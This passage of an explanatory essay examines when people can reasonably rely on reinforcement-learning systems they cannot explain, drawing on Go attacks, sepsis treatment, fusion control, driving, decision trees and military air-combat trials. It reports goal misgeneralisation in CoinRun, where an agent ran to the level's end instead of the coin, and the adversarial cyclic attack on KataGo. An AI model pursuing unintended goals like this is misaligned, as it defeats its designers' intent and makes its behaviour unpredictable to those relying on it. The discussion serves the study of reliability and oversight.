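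In their toy networks, those with more superposition were generally easier to fool. Training the networks to resist attack also reduced superposition. They found indirect signs of the same effect in the image classifier ResNet18. They think superposition is at least one cause of such failures, and perhaps the main one.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) make a more limited claim in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They argue that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it. In a small artificial task, they used the overlaps between features to calculate which change to the input should fool the network most effectively. A standard attack method found almost the same changes. They also found that when two networks arranged their features similarly, up to 98 per cent of the attacks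 on one also worked on the other, compared with 5 per cent when the arrangements differed. This might help explain why Go programs share weaknesses.

Neither study looked at a Go network, and the cyclic attack differs from the attacks they examined. An attacker typically fools an image classifier by making tiny changes to many pixels, and these changes look like noise. The cyclic attack uses ordinary stones to build a shape that people can recognise, describe and copy by hand. A faulty general rule, such as the one Wu proposed, explains this more directly than an accumulation of unrelated overlaps. Both explanations could be right, since the network may count badly on rings partly because it has no separate feature for them. KataGo's networks from before and after the cyclic training are public, so researchers could check whether superposition decreased, though the later networks also differ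 in size and training time.

### Different goals behind the same record

KataGo plays rings badly, but a system can also fail while acting competently if it has learned to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In 2022, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues demonstrated it with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a figure runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin.

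During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. The network earned a reward for reaching the coin and became very good at the game. The researchers then put the coin in other places. The figure still avoided the monsters and cleared the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The network had learned to go right, or something close to it.

No number of training levels could have shown this in advance. Let C be the hypothesis that the network heads for the coin, and R the hypothesis that it heads for the right-hand end. By the rules of probability,

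P(C | record) / P(R | record) = [P(record | C) / P(record | R)] × [P(C) / P(R)]

If the coin is always at the right-hand end, both hypotheses predict the same behaviour. The first ratio on the right side is therefore 1, and the record doesn't change the odds between C and R. Even a million perfect runs in CoinRun would give no evidence about which goal the network has. AlphaGo Master's record was more useful, because each further win would have lowered the upper bound on Master's loss rate, at least against similar opponents.

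Knowing what the designers rewarded is also not enough to predict behaviour. It helped explain AlphaGo's slack-looking endgame moves, but in CoinRun it would lead an observer to conclude, wrongly, that the agent seeks the coin. It would also mislead an observer of the Sokoban network, which was penalised for every step in training but does not compare the lengths of routes when it plans.

The CoinRun experiment shows what the network does when the coin moves. It does not show that the network has a goal, in the sense of an internal representation of the right-hand end that guides its actions. The network may have learned a collection of habits that amount to running right. The difference may not matter much for predicting what it will do on a new level, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to find the goal inside the network and change it.

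In CoinRun, the network ignored the coin much less often when the researchers placed it at random in just a few per cent of the training levels. In those levels, the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level led to different behaviour, so training could reward only the first. The researchers could build such levels because they already suspected that the network might learn to head for the end instead of the coin. In a more complicated task, the designers may not think of the alternative goal until the system acts on it.

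## When it is reasonable to rely on a system nobody can explain

A person trusts a system when she expects it to do well at something that matters to her, and relies on it when she acts on its output without checking it. Her reliance is justified if she has good evidence that the system will do well enough at this task, in these conditions, compared with the alternatives. People can rely on a system without trusting it, as nervous air passengers do, and they can trust one without good evidence.

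Andrulis and colleagues point out that an expert who delegates a decision to an AI system can't completely verify its suggestion and all the possible consequences. The evidence for relying on the system has to come from knowing how it works or from testing it, and researchers disagree about which matters more.

### Interpretable models or tested ones

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that designers should start with a model that people can follow, such as a short list of rules. The usual alternative is to train a black box and then build a second model to explain it. If the second model agreed with the first everywhere, nobody would need the first. If it agrees in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

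An explanation can closely match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in American data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions even though the model never uses race.

COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 items of information about each person. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict equally well. The length of the questionnaire also makes mistakes likely. If each of 130 answers has a 1 per cent chance of a typing error, about 73 per cent of questionnaires will contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73). In a project on New York's electricity grid, Rudin found that the performance of different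 algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent, but that models people could read helped them find faults in the data and so improve the predictions. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and notes that a well-known chart of it by DARPA, the American defence research agency, is not based on any data.

Rudin's evidence comes mainly from tables of meaningful features, such as age or the number of arrests. She accepted that some high-stakes task might need a black box, but she had not found one. Go has no such table, and programs with hand-written knowledge never came close to AlphaGo's strength, so her results give little reason to expect that a short list of rules could play as well.

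The philosopher Alex John London defends the use of accurate medical systems that nobody can explain. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) recounts his argument. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that how lithium affects mood is still uncertain after half a century. In his view, it matters most to patients that a treatment works. If doctors choose a simpler but less accurate model, patients' health suffers, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He would restrict each system to the tasks for which tests have established its accuracy, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

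A case from 2015 supports both sides. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that models trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. These patients did die less often, because hospitals gave them intensive care, but a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. People noticed the problem because they could read one of the models, which supports Rudin's argument. London replies that the mistake would be to use a prediction made under current care to decide who needs care. A readable model can even encourage this mistake, because people take its associations for causes.

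Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that accuracy alone doesn't make patients better. A doctor has to interpret the output and act on it, and may ignore a system she can't understand. In a study they cite, some pathologists wanted a program that only pointed out suspicious areas, and didn't mind if it was often wrong. A less accurate system that doctors can understand could therefore lead to better treatment. This is possible, but Hatherley and colleagues cite no trial in which it happened.

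### When the comparison with drugs holds

The comparison with aspirin depends on how people test drugs. In a controlled trial, researchers choose at random which patients receive the drug, so the two groups differ systematically only in the treatment. A difference in survival that is too large to be luck must come from the drug, even if nobody knows how it works.

A trial's result also has to hold for later patients. In drug trials it usually does, because human bodies change little from one year to the next. It may not for a network, because a hospital's equipment, habits and mix of patients can change much faster. A network that has been retrained also needs a new trial, as a new drug would.

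Finally, relying on a treatment nobody can explain is reasonable only if nothing is searching for cases in which it fails. Doctors also used penicillin before they understood it, and the early trials could not reveal how well it would work decades later, after bacteria had evolved resistance. Evolution finds such failures blindly, but the adversaries that beat KataGo were trained to find them.

### Treating sepsis

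Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors give fluids and, if blood pressure stays too low, vasopressors, which constrict the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40 per cent of patients with septic shock, the severe form of sepsis, die in hospital, and experts still disagree about how to balance the two treatments.

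*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) introduced a program that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. It divides a patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigns each block to one of 750 states, based on measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. For each state, it chooses among 25 combinations of doses. The developers used the records of 17,083 patients to estimate how each combination changes a patient's state. They then calculated which choices should lead to the highest reward, where a patient who survived 90 days counted as +100 and one who died counted as −100.

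The Artificial Intelligence Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis, uses reinforcement learning without a deep network. Its policy is a list of 750 recommendations that would fit on a few sheets of paper. Even so, in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, its developers Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) concede that their ranking of the measurements by overall importance doesn't explain the advice for an individual patient. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later replaced the core of the method with a deep reinforcement learning algorithm in *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm*.

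Evaluating the recommendations was harder than reading them. The developers couldn't see what would have happened to past patients under other doses, so they reweighted the outcomes that did happen:

V = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the outcome of patient i. The weight wᵢ is the product, over all time steps, of the ratio of the probability that the program would choose the dose the patient received to the probability that doctors would. Patients therefore have little weight unless their doctors treated them as the program would have.

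The records average about 14 time steps per patient. Suppose doctors chose the program's preferred dose 70 per cent of the time, a generous assumption given 25 options. Their choices would match the program's at all 14 steps for about 0.7 per cent of patients (0.7¹⁴), or about 116 of the 17,083. An estimate for the whole population would then depend mostly on a small and probably unusual group.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis?*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) found that a policy of giving no drugs at all scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 runs of the AI Clinician's original evaluation. They also built their own version from the data of 5,366 patients, and it recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours.

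Komorowski and colleagues reply that the estimate for the no-drug policy uses only patients who received no drugs, and that these were the healthiest. Their program recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave, so it hasn't simply learned to do nothing. They also object, fairly, that Jeter and colleagues had tested a different model and that one patient proves little. But their reply confirms that the method can favour a bad policy by selecting healthy patients, and they don't show how much this selection affected their program's score. The 2018 paper's other main finding, that mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched the program's, has a similar weakness, because patients who receive unusual doses may be sicker to begin with.

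Instead of explaining the program's recommendations, the developers limited it to doses that doctors gave fairly often. The limit is loose, since in 237 of the 750 states, 5 per cent or less of the recorded decisions matched the recommendation. Komorowski and colleagues called the program "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazards that doctors recognise. The program made fewer hazardous recommendations than doctors in three of the four, and retraining it with penalties for hazards improved it further, but these tests used old records. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, write that the field faces a "severe evaluation challenge", and the review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* still calls for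 prospective tests before anyone deploys such systems. In 2025 Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues narrowed the question to when doctors should start one drug, vasopressin, but also worked from records. No randomised trial seems to have shown that the AI Clinician saves lives.

The sepsis program therefore fails the first condition of the drug comparison, because it has not been tested in a trial. Making the program easier to understand would not replace that trial, though a doctor who sees it withhold treatment from a patient in shock can at least object.

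### Controlling fusion plasma

In 2022 Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used deep reinforcement learning to control the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold extremely hot gas in place. Their network read the machine's magnetic sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils, 10,000 times a second. It learned entirely in a physics simulator and worked on the real machine without further training. It held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate droplets at once.

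Nobody can review decisions at this speed, so the team relied on other safeguards. During training, the simulator ended an attempt whenever the plasma entered a condition that the machine could not tolerate or the simulator could not model well, and the network learned to avoid such conditions. On the real machine, a conventional controller formed each plasma and then handed control to the network. Each experiment lasted only seconds, and the team could compare the plasma's shape with the one they had requested.

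The case for relying on an unexplained controller is much better for plasma control than for sepsis treatment. Engineers can repeat an experiment with the same settings, the physics doesn't change, and no opponent is searching for the network's weaknesses. A failure on this machine usually ruins one experiment. On a large future reactor, a sudden loss of the plasma could damage the machine, so a few hundred good runs would justify less reliance on the controller.

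Later work has improved and extended the method. In 2023 Brendan Tracey and colleagues reported more accurate plasma shapes and faster training. In 2024 Jaemin Seo and colleagues used a network on DIII-D, an American tokamak, to avoid an instability that can end the plasma. A second network estimated the risk of the instability in advance, so operators could set a limit on that risk for the controller to stay below. The limit is measurable, but it doesn't explain why the controller takes each action.

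### Driving

Cars on public roads meet conditions that no developer has listed. In 2018 Alex Kendall and colleagues at the British company Wayve used reinforcement learning to train a real car to follow a lane. The reward was the distance the car covered before a safety driver had to take over. Since then, most such training has moved into simulators. In 2025 Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy by self-play over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Self-play left KataGo with a weakness that its own games never exposed, so simulated distance alone is limited evidence of safety.

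Testing a self-driving car on real roads takes a long time. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated that a car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death to show that it causes no more deaths than American drivers, whose rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. They used the rule of three, which divides 3 by the death rate per mile (3 / 0.0000000109). A major change to the software would weaken the result.

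Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, examined what information driving networks encode about the vehicles around them. They studied one network trained by reinforcement learning and two that learned from recorded traffic. They used linear probes to predict, from the networks' activations, which 12.5-metre-wide grid square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

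The network trained by reinforcement learning covered 99 per cent of the distance to its goals, with few collisions. Before a crash, though, the probes showed a clear signal for the other vehicle mainly in the last ten steps, or one second. A car braking hard from 50 kilometres an hour needs about two seconds to stop. This comparison is biased because it covers only drives that ended in a crash and leaves out any in which the network detected a danger early and avoided it. The finding therefore does not describe how the network usually drives.

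Jeon and colleagues also removed all the other vehicles from the scenes. The networks then left the road more often, even though driving should have become easier. They had apparently come to depend on traffic, which their scores in normal traffic did not show.

In another experiment, the researchers changed a network's internal prediction for one vehicle by adding a probe's direction to the activations, then used a second probe to read the car's own plan. In the network trained by reinforcement learning, the plan changed in 37 of 58 cases, which is evidence that predictions affect plans. But 53 of the 58 cases introduced a false threat, and only five corrected a mistaken prediction. The experiment also measured only the plan read by the probe, and didn't test whether the car avoided a collision. The method is already useful for finding situations to test, but it isn't yet enough to certify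 a car.

### Replacing the network with a decision tree

If people can't read a network, they may be able to copy its behaviour into something they can read. VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, copies a trained policy into a decision tree. Each path through the tree is a series of tests, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle, and ends in an action.

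A tree that only imitates recorded games soon makes a small mistake and reaches a position that the records don't cover. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, asks the network what it would have done in the positions that arise, adds the answers to the training data and builds a new tree. It repeats this many times, and it gives more weight to positions where the choice matters:

weight(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

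Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the future reward after action a in position s. If the ball is far away and every action is worth about 0.9, the weight is close to zero, and the tree doesn't need to account for that position. If the right action is worth 0.9 and the wrong one −1, the weight is 1.9. A small tree can then use its few tests for positions where mistakes greatly reduce the reward.

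The method worked on simple control tasks. For cart-pole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, a three-node tree was enough. For the video game Pong, a 769-node tree matched the network's perfect score, using features such as the ball's position and speed instead of the raw screen. For a simplified Pong, the researchers wrote the tree and the ball's motion as equations and had a program check every possible starting position at once. The program first found a case in which the tree loses. After the researchers made the paddle slightly longer, the program proved that the tree never loses.

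A formal proof of this kind covers every position in the model, which no number of test games can do. Nobody has to understand the tree, and few people could make sense of its 769 nodes, but the proof does require equations for the environment and an exact statement of what must never happen. Engineers can write both for a ball and a paddle, but nobody can write them for a patient with sepsis.

The method fails much earlier in Go. Suppose a tree must determine whether a group with 20 neighbouring points has exactly one liberty, checking one point at a time. It can stop as soon as it finds a second empty point, but it still needs 210 endings. These cover one shape in one place, and the tree needs new branches for every other shape and place. People could solve this problem by supplying the number of liberties as a ready-made feature, but they would then have to supply every other feature that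 matters. Even a perfect copy of the policy network would play much worse than the full program, because it would lack the search.

Recent work has improved the trees but has not removed this limit. In 2025 Sascha Marton and colleagues trained decision trees directly by reinforcement learning, which avoids the losses that come from starting with a network. In the same year Hector Kohler and colleagues copied networks into several kinds of small program and found that no single kind best balanced readability and performance on every task.

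In *Interpretable by Design*, Zakershahrak (2025) instead built a network with separate parts for working out facts such as which squares an agent can reach. The tests used only small grid worlds.

| Training | Accuracy on reachable squares | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Acting only | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Questions only | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.82 |

The network trained only on questions identified almost exactly where it could go but still acted badly. Correct answers about the surroundings therefore don't prove that the part choosing the actions uses the same information, and a user who takes those answers as reasons for an action may be mistaken.

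Engineers can also leave the network as it is and check something simpler. In a design that Lui Sha described in 2001, a complicated controller runs the machine while the machine stays within limits from which a simple, proven controller can recover. If the machine approaches those limits, the simple controller takes over. Engineers need to prove only that the simple controller and the switch work correctly. This approach suits machines whose physics is well understood, but in Go, no simple player could rescue a ring of stones once it was lost.

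### Do explanations improve decisions?

Human review is the most common substitute for explanation in medicine, and it helps only if people can tell good advice from bad. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a study by the AI Clinician's developers, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluids and vasopressors for patients shown on a screen. The program's advice strongly influenced their doses, but adding a list of the measurements that mattered most made no further difference. Doctors who said they found the explanations useful were no more likely to have been influenced by them.

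A more realistic study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin and a nurse. The doctors rejected 92 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29 per cent of the safe ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would reject 46 of them and about 276 safe ones, so only one rejection in seven would prevent an unsafe dose. Eye-tracking showed that doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not look longer at the explanations for them.

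The unsafe doses in this study were ones most doctors would find inappropriate. If a system is better than doctors, some of its best advice will look inappropriate too. This is the study's "mysterious oracle dilemma", and AlphaGo's move 37 is a harmless example. Reviewers protect patients from obvious mistakes, but they also discard some of the advice that would make a superhuman system useful.

Other experiments found that explanations can make people accept more advice without making them better at judging it. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people advice on judging reviews and answering law-school test questions, and found that explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians'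 accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw heat maps of what the model had used, their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without advice, and the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

Explanations can help when checking them takes less effort than solving the problem. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in a 2023 study with mazes, in which people relied less on wrong advice if the explanation made the error easy to see. A principal variation, the sequence of moves a program expects from both sides, can help a Go player in the same way, but a list of the blood values that most influenced a prediction gives a doctor nothing comparable to check.

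Counting how often people agree with the machine may also miss part of its influence. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) sorts physicians' choices into the treatment the AI mentioned, neighbouring doses and all others. A physician who rejects the advice but moves her own dose towards it would count as independent in a study that measured only agreement.

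### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Act doesn't require these systems to be interpretable by construction. Providers must supply instructions that state a system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits, and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it, and who stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

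Article 86 gives individuals a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It applies to most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, if the decision has legal effects or similarly serious consequences for the person. A bank could probably explain which facts counted against an applicant without describing what happens inside a network. The Act sets no standard for how faithful the explanation must be, so the problem Rudin raises remains.

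The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a program that recommends drug doses would normally belong to the second group, as a medical device. Cars fall under separate vehicle-approval laws, and the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it revises them. A controller that scientists develop and use solely for fusion research is exempt.

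## Deep reinforcement learning in military systems

Armed forces took an early interest in deep reinforcement learning, and the United States has openly tested it in simulated and real air combat. Almost everything the public knows about this work concerns experiments rather than weapons in service. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes.

### What military writers saw in AlphaGo

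According to The National Interest's *The Next U.S.-China Arms Race*, AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol fascinated the highest levels of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA usually studies foreign wars for lessons, but its thinking about AI drew on this Go match. The Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting* describes one lesson the PLA took from it, that an AI system could devise better tactics than a human in a game comparable to a war-game. Major General Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University was then exploring AI for war-games, where a more intelligent simulated enemy could make exercises more useful.

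*AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) connected the matches with a Chinese idea of future "intelligentized" warfare. Kania later noted that PLA writings use the term somewhat inconsistently. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from the Washington research institute CSBA, adds that the PLA had not adopted a definition of the term and that the theorists' writings are not authoritative. These writings are better evidence of what Chinese officers discussed than of what China planned to build.

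In August 2016, five months after the Lee match, Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented a new programme from the US defence research agency DARPA to possible contractors. On his opening slide, he gave AlphaGo and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson as examples of a new age of AI, and warned that such systems would be less effective if they could not explain their decisions to users. Gunning was introducing a programme about explanation, and three years later DARPA named an air-combat contest after AlphaGo, so his warning does not show that Americans worried about opacity while the Chinese admired the tactics.

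### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe a contest they organised at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory from 2019 to 2020. It tested whether AI agents could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. Eight teams wrote agents to fly simulated F-16 fighters, one against one. The simulator used an open-source model of the aircraft's flight and ran much faster than real time. The laboratory also supplied practice opponents, the strongest of which had trained by self-play against earlier versions of itself, much as AlphaGo had.

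Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the entry from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The simulator gave each agent the opponent's exact position, velocity, orientation and remaining health, with no sensor noise, and accepted new commands 50 times per simulated second. It did not model individual shots. An aircraft took damage whenever it was inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its opponent's nose, at a distance d between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

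D = (3000 − d) / 2500

This gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or it flew below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted five minutes was a draw.

An agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the final against Lockheed's agent by 16 kills to 4. On the same day, 20 August 2020, Heron's agent won all five fights against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. Banger was a graduate of the US Air Force's course for weapons instructors, and wore a virtual-reality headset whose display was meant to match the information the agent received. Pope and colleagues report that their agent also beat a graduate of the course 5–0.

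Five wins are too few to show that Heron's agent would rarely lose. By the method applied earlier to AlphaGo Master's 60 games, they are compatible with a loss rate of up to 45 per cent, even against the same pilot using the same tactics. The pilot, Banger, also changed his tactics. He began with manoeuvres close to those that F-16 pilots learn, and the agent shot him down quickly as the two aircraft met. In the last fight he survived the first passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight, though he still lost.

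Heron's agent owed much of its success to very accurate gun attacks from the front. American pilots don't practise these against each other because the aircraft may collide. Lockheed's agent also attacked head-on, and its rewards largely explain why. It consisted of three separately trained policies and a fourth network that chose between them ten times a second. One policy earned rewards for getting behind the opponent, as human pilots try to do. The other two earned rewards for pointing at the opponent from any direction and for having it in their sights. They lost rewards for being in the opponent's sights or flying too low, but only the first policy lost rewards for coming too close.

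Like the explanation for AlphaGo's slack-looking endgame moves, this one relies on knowing what the designers rewarded. The division into policies also helps, because a log of the fourth network's choices shows whether, at any moment, the agent was manoeuvring for position or going for a shot. But the log doesn't show why the network switched, and each of the three policies is itself a network with 12,288 hidden units.

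Lockheed's team also found that the same agent could behave differently on different computers. Given identical inputs, its network produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million between types of graphics processor. These differences recurred 50 times a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss. Pope and colleagues suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently. They retrained the agent with its inputs cut to six decimal places and its commands to two. This removes most small differences but can enlarge a few. If one processor computes a command of 0.1299999 and another 0.1300001, cutting them to two places gives 0.12 and 0.13. A copy of an agent therefore reliably shows what the original will do only if it runs on the same hardware.

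### Learned agents in a real F-16

The trials prepared the way for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which moved learned agents into the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. At the time, according to Pope and colleagues, autopilots and similar flight software followed fixed rules because people generally did not trust AI to control an aircraft. The agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. They fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons, and a safety pilot on board could take over. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but some differences from the simulations (DARPA, 2023).

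In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team built up from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones and then to nose-to-nose engagements, according to an officer of the Air Force Test Pilot School quoted in The Debrief. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* announced the tests in April 2024 as the first of their kind. The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight* reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That was probably their combined speed, which would put them little more than a second apart. The Air Force did not say who won, so the tests are no evidence that the agent fights better than a pilot.

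The test flights are somewhat better evidence that the AI can fly safely. The team added safety algorithms to the software, and according to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense (2024), the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. The safety pilots could switch off the AI but never had to. However, according to Fox Business' *Air Force confirms first successful AI dogfight*, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so the flights did not all test the same software. Even if they had, 21 flights without a takeover would be compatible with pilots needing to take over on up to 13 per cent of flights.

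Hefron told Defense News, in *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), that the programme was more about "building trust in responsible AI" than about dogfighting. In 2021 DARPA described using sensors in a small jet trainer to record pilots' physical reactions, which offered clues to whether they trusted the AI. DARPA doesn't seem to have published detailed results. Such measurements can show that a pilot is at ease, but not whether the agent deserves the pilot's trust, because a pilot may stay calm during a dangerous manoeuvre.

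Later projects have moved towards groups of aircraft and longer distances. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme deals with fights between several aircraft beyond visual range, where sensors give only uncertain information. The Air Force has also been converting F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida for more tests of autonomous flight. In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let Helsing's AI agent fly a Gripen E fighter in exercises beyond visual range, with a safety pilot on board.

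The Air Force's first two prototype combat drones, which are meant to accompany crewed fighters, first flew in 2025. By early 2026, software from Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021, was flying one of them in tests. Public descriptions of the drones give little detail about how much of their software comes from reinforcement learning and how much from hand-written rules, so it may have less in common with Heron's AlphaDogfight system than the shared ownership suggests.

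### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The programme that Gunning had presented in 2016 started in May 2017 and lasted four years. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists eleven teams developing explainable systems. Six of the teams worked on autonomous systems. The typical user was an operator who sends a drone on missions. After a simulated mission, the system would explain its main decisions, and the operator would decide which tasks to give it next. The explanations did not have to cover low-level motor control.

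DARPA wanted "appropriate trust", meaning that users should know when to rely on a system and when not to. The teams therefore planned experiments comparing people who received full explanations with those who received partial ones or none. They measured whether users were satisfied and, as a more demanding test, whether they could predict the system's behaviour and did better at the task.

A team led by the company Charles River Analytics began with the Atari game Amidar. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, report that their agent played about as well as a person and appeared to dodge enemies skilfully. The team wanted to explain its moves by showing what it would have done in slightly different situations, but found no consistent logic in its reactions. When they removed enemies, moved the player or marked parts of the board as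 already visited, its score fell sharply. They concluded that the agent had memorised good actions for familiar situations, and called its actions "fundamentally unexplainable".

"It learned this action for screens like this one" is still a true explanation of the agent's moves, and it would warn an operator not to rely on the agent elsewhere. But the operator could not explain those moves by a purpose such as avoiding enemies, because the agent did not act on that purpose consistently.

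The team then tested whether other learning methods cope better with change. They trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, then started them from a much wider range of positions. PPO, a widely used method, kept the pole up for 500 steps in 92 per cent of tests, compared with 82 per cent for DQN, the older method behind the Amidar agent. MuZero, AlphaGo's successor, was the best of the three for up to 50 steps, the furthest ahead the team had trained it to predict, but came second over 500. MuZero needed too much computing power for the team to test it on anything more complicated, so these experiments provide little evidence about systems designed like AlphaGo.

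The team used the strategy game StarCraft II to study people working with an AI partner. Their first version was so complex that nobody could have explained the AI's behaviour to a non-expert in the hour available. In a more carefully balanced version, explanations helped players recognise when the AI would do well, and the players' results improved. The researchers found no evidence of a similar improvement without explanations. Many players started with badly mistaken ideas about the AI, which they had picked up from computer opponents in commercial games.

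Other results were weaker. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that explanations increased users' trust in and acceptance of a system, but this does not mean that users judged it more accurately. Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021), in *Explaining autonomous drones*, tested whether explanations taught people to tell which of two simulated drones was better for a mission. They report only a small effect when the explanation came after the drone's decision, and suggest giving explanations before people decide.

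In DARPA's 2021 retrospective, Gunning and three colleagues concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user and task. People preferred systems that gave explanations, but performed better with them only if the task was hard enough for help to matter. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. The programme showed that explanations can help people use a learned agent, at least in small tasks, but it did not produce a general way to make such agents understandable.

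### How combat differs from Go

AlphaGo's success depended on features of Go that a simulated dogfight keeps only in part and that real combat mostly lacks.

| | Go | AlphaDogfight | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The whole board | The exact state of both aircraft | Incomplete, noisy and sometimes false |
| Rules | Exact | A good model of flight | Physics and equipment that no simulator fully reproduces |
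| Objective | Win the game | Destroy one aircraft and survive | Several aims that people weigh differently |
| Opponent's options | Place a stone or pass | Fly the same type of aircraft | Hide, jam, deceive, use other weapons or refuse to fight |

DeMay and colleagues call the perfect information in their trials unrealistic. It may have mattered because the agent had to keep its nose within one degree of the opponent. At 3,000 feet, one degree corresponds to about 52 feet, roughly the length of an F-16. If a sensor misjudged the opponent's direction by more than one degree, an agent that aimed perfectly by its data would miss. Pope and colleagues planned to add imperfect information to their simulator before trying the method on real aircraft.

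A learned controller can work despite errors in the simulator used to train it, as the fusion experiments show, but an enemy may look for situations where the simulator was wrong. Practice under real conditions is also scarce. AlphaGo Zero played millions of practice games under the same rules as its later matches, while the X-62A team had 21 flights.

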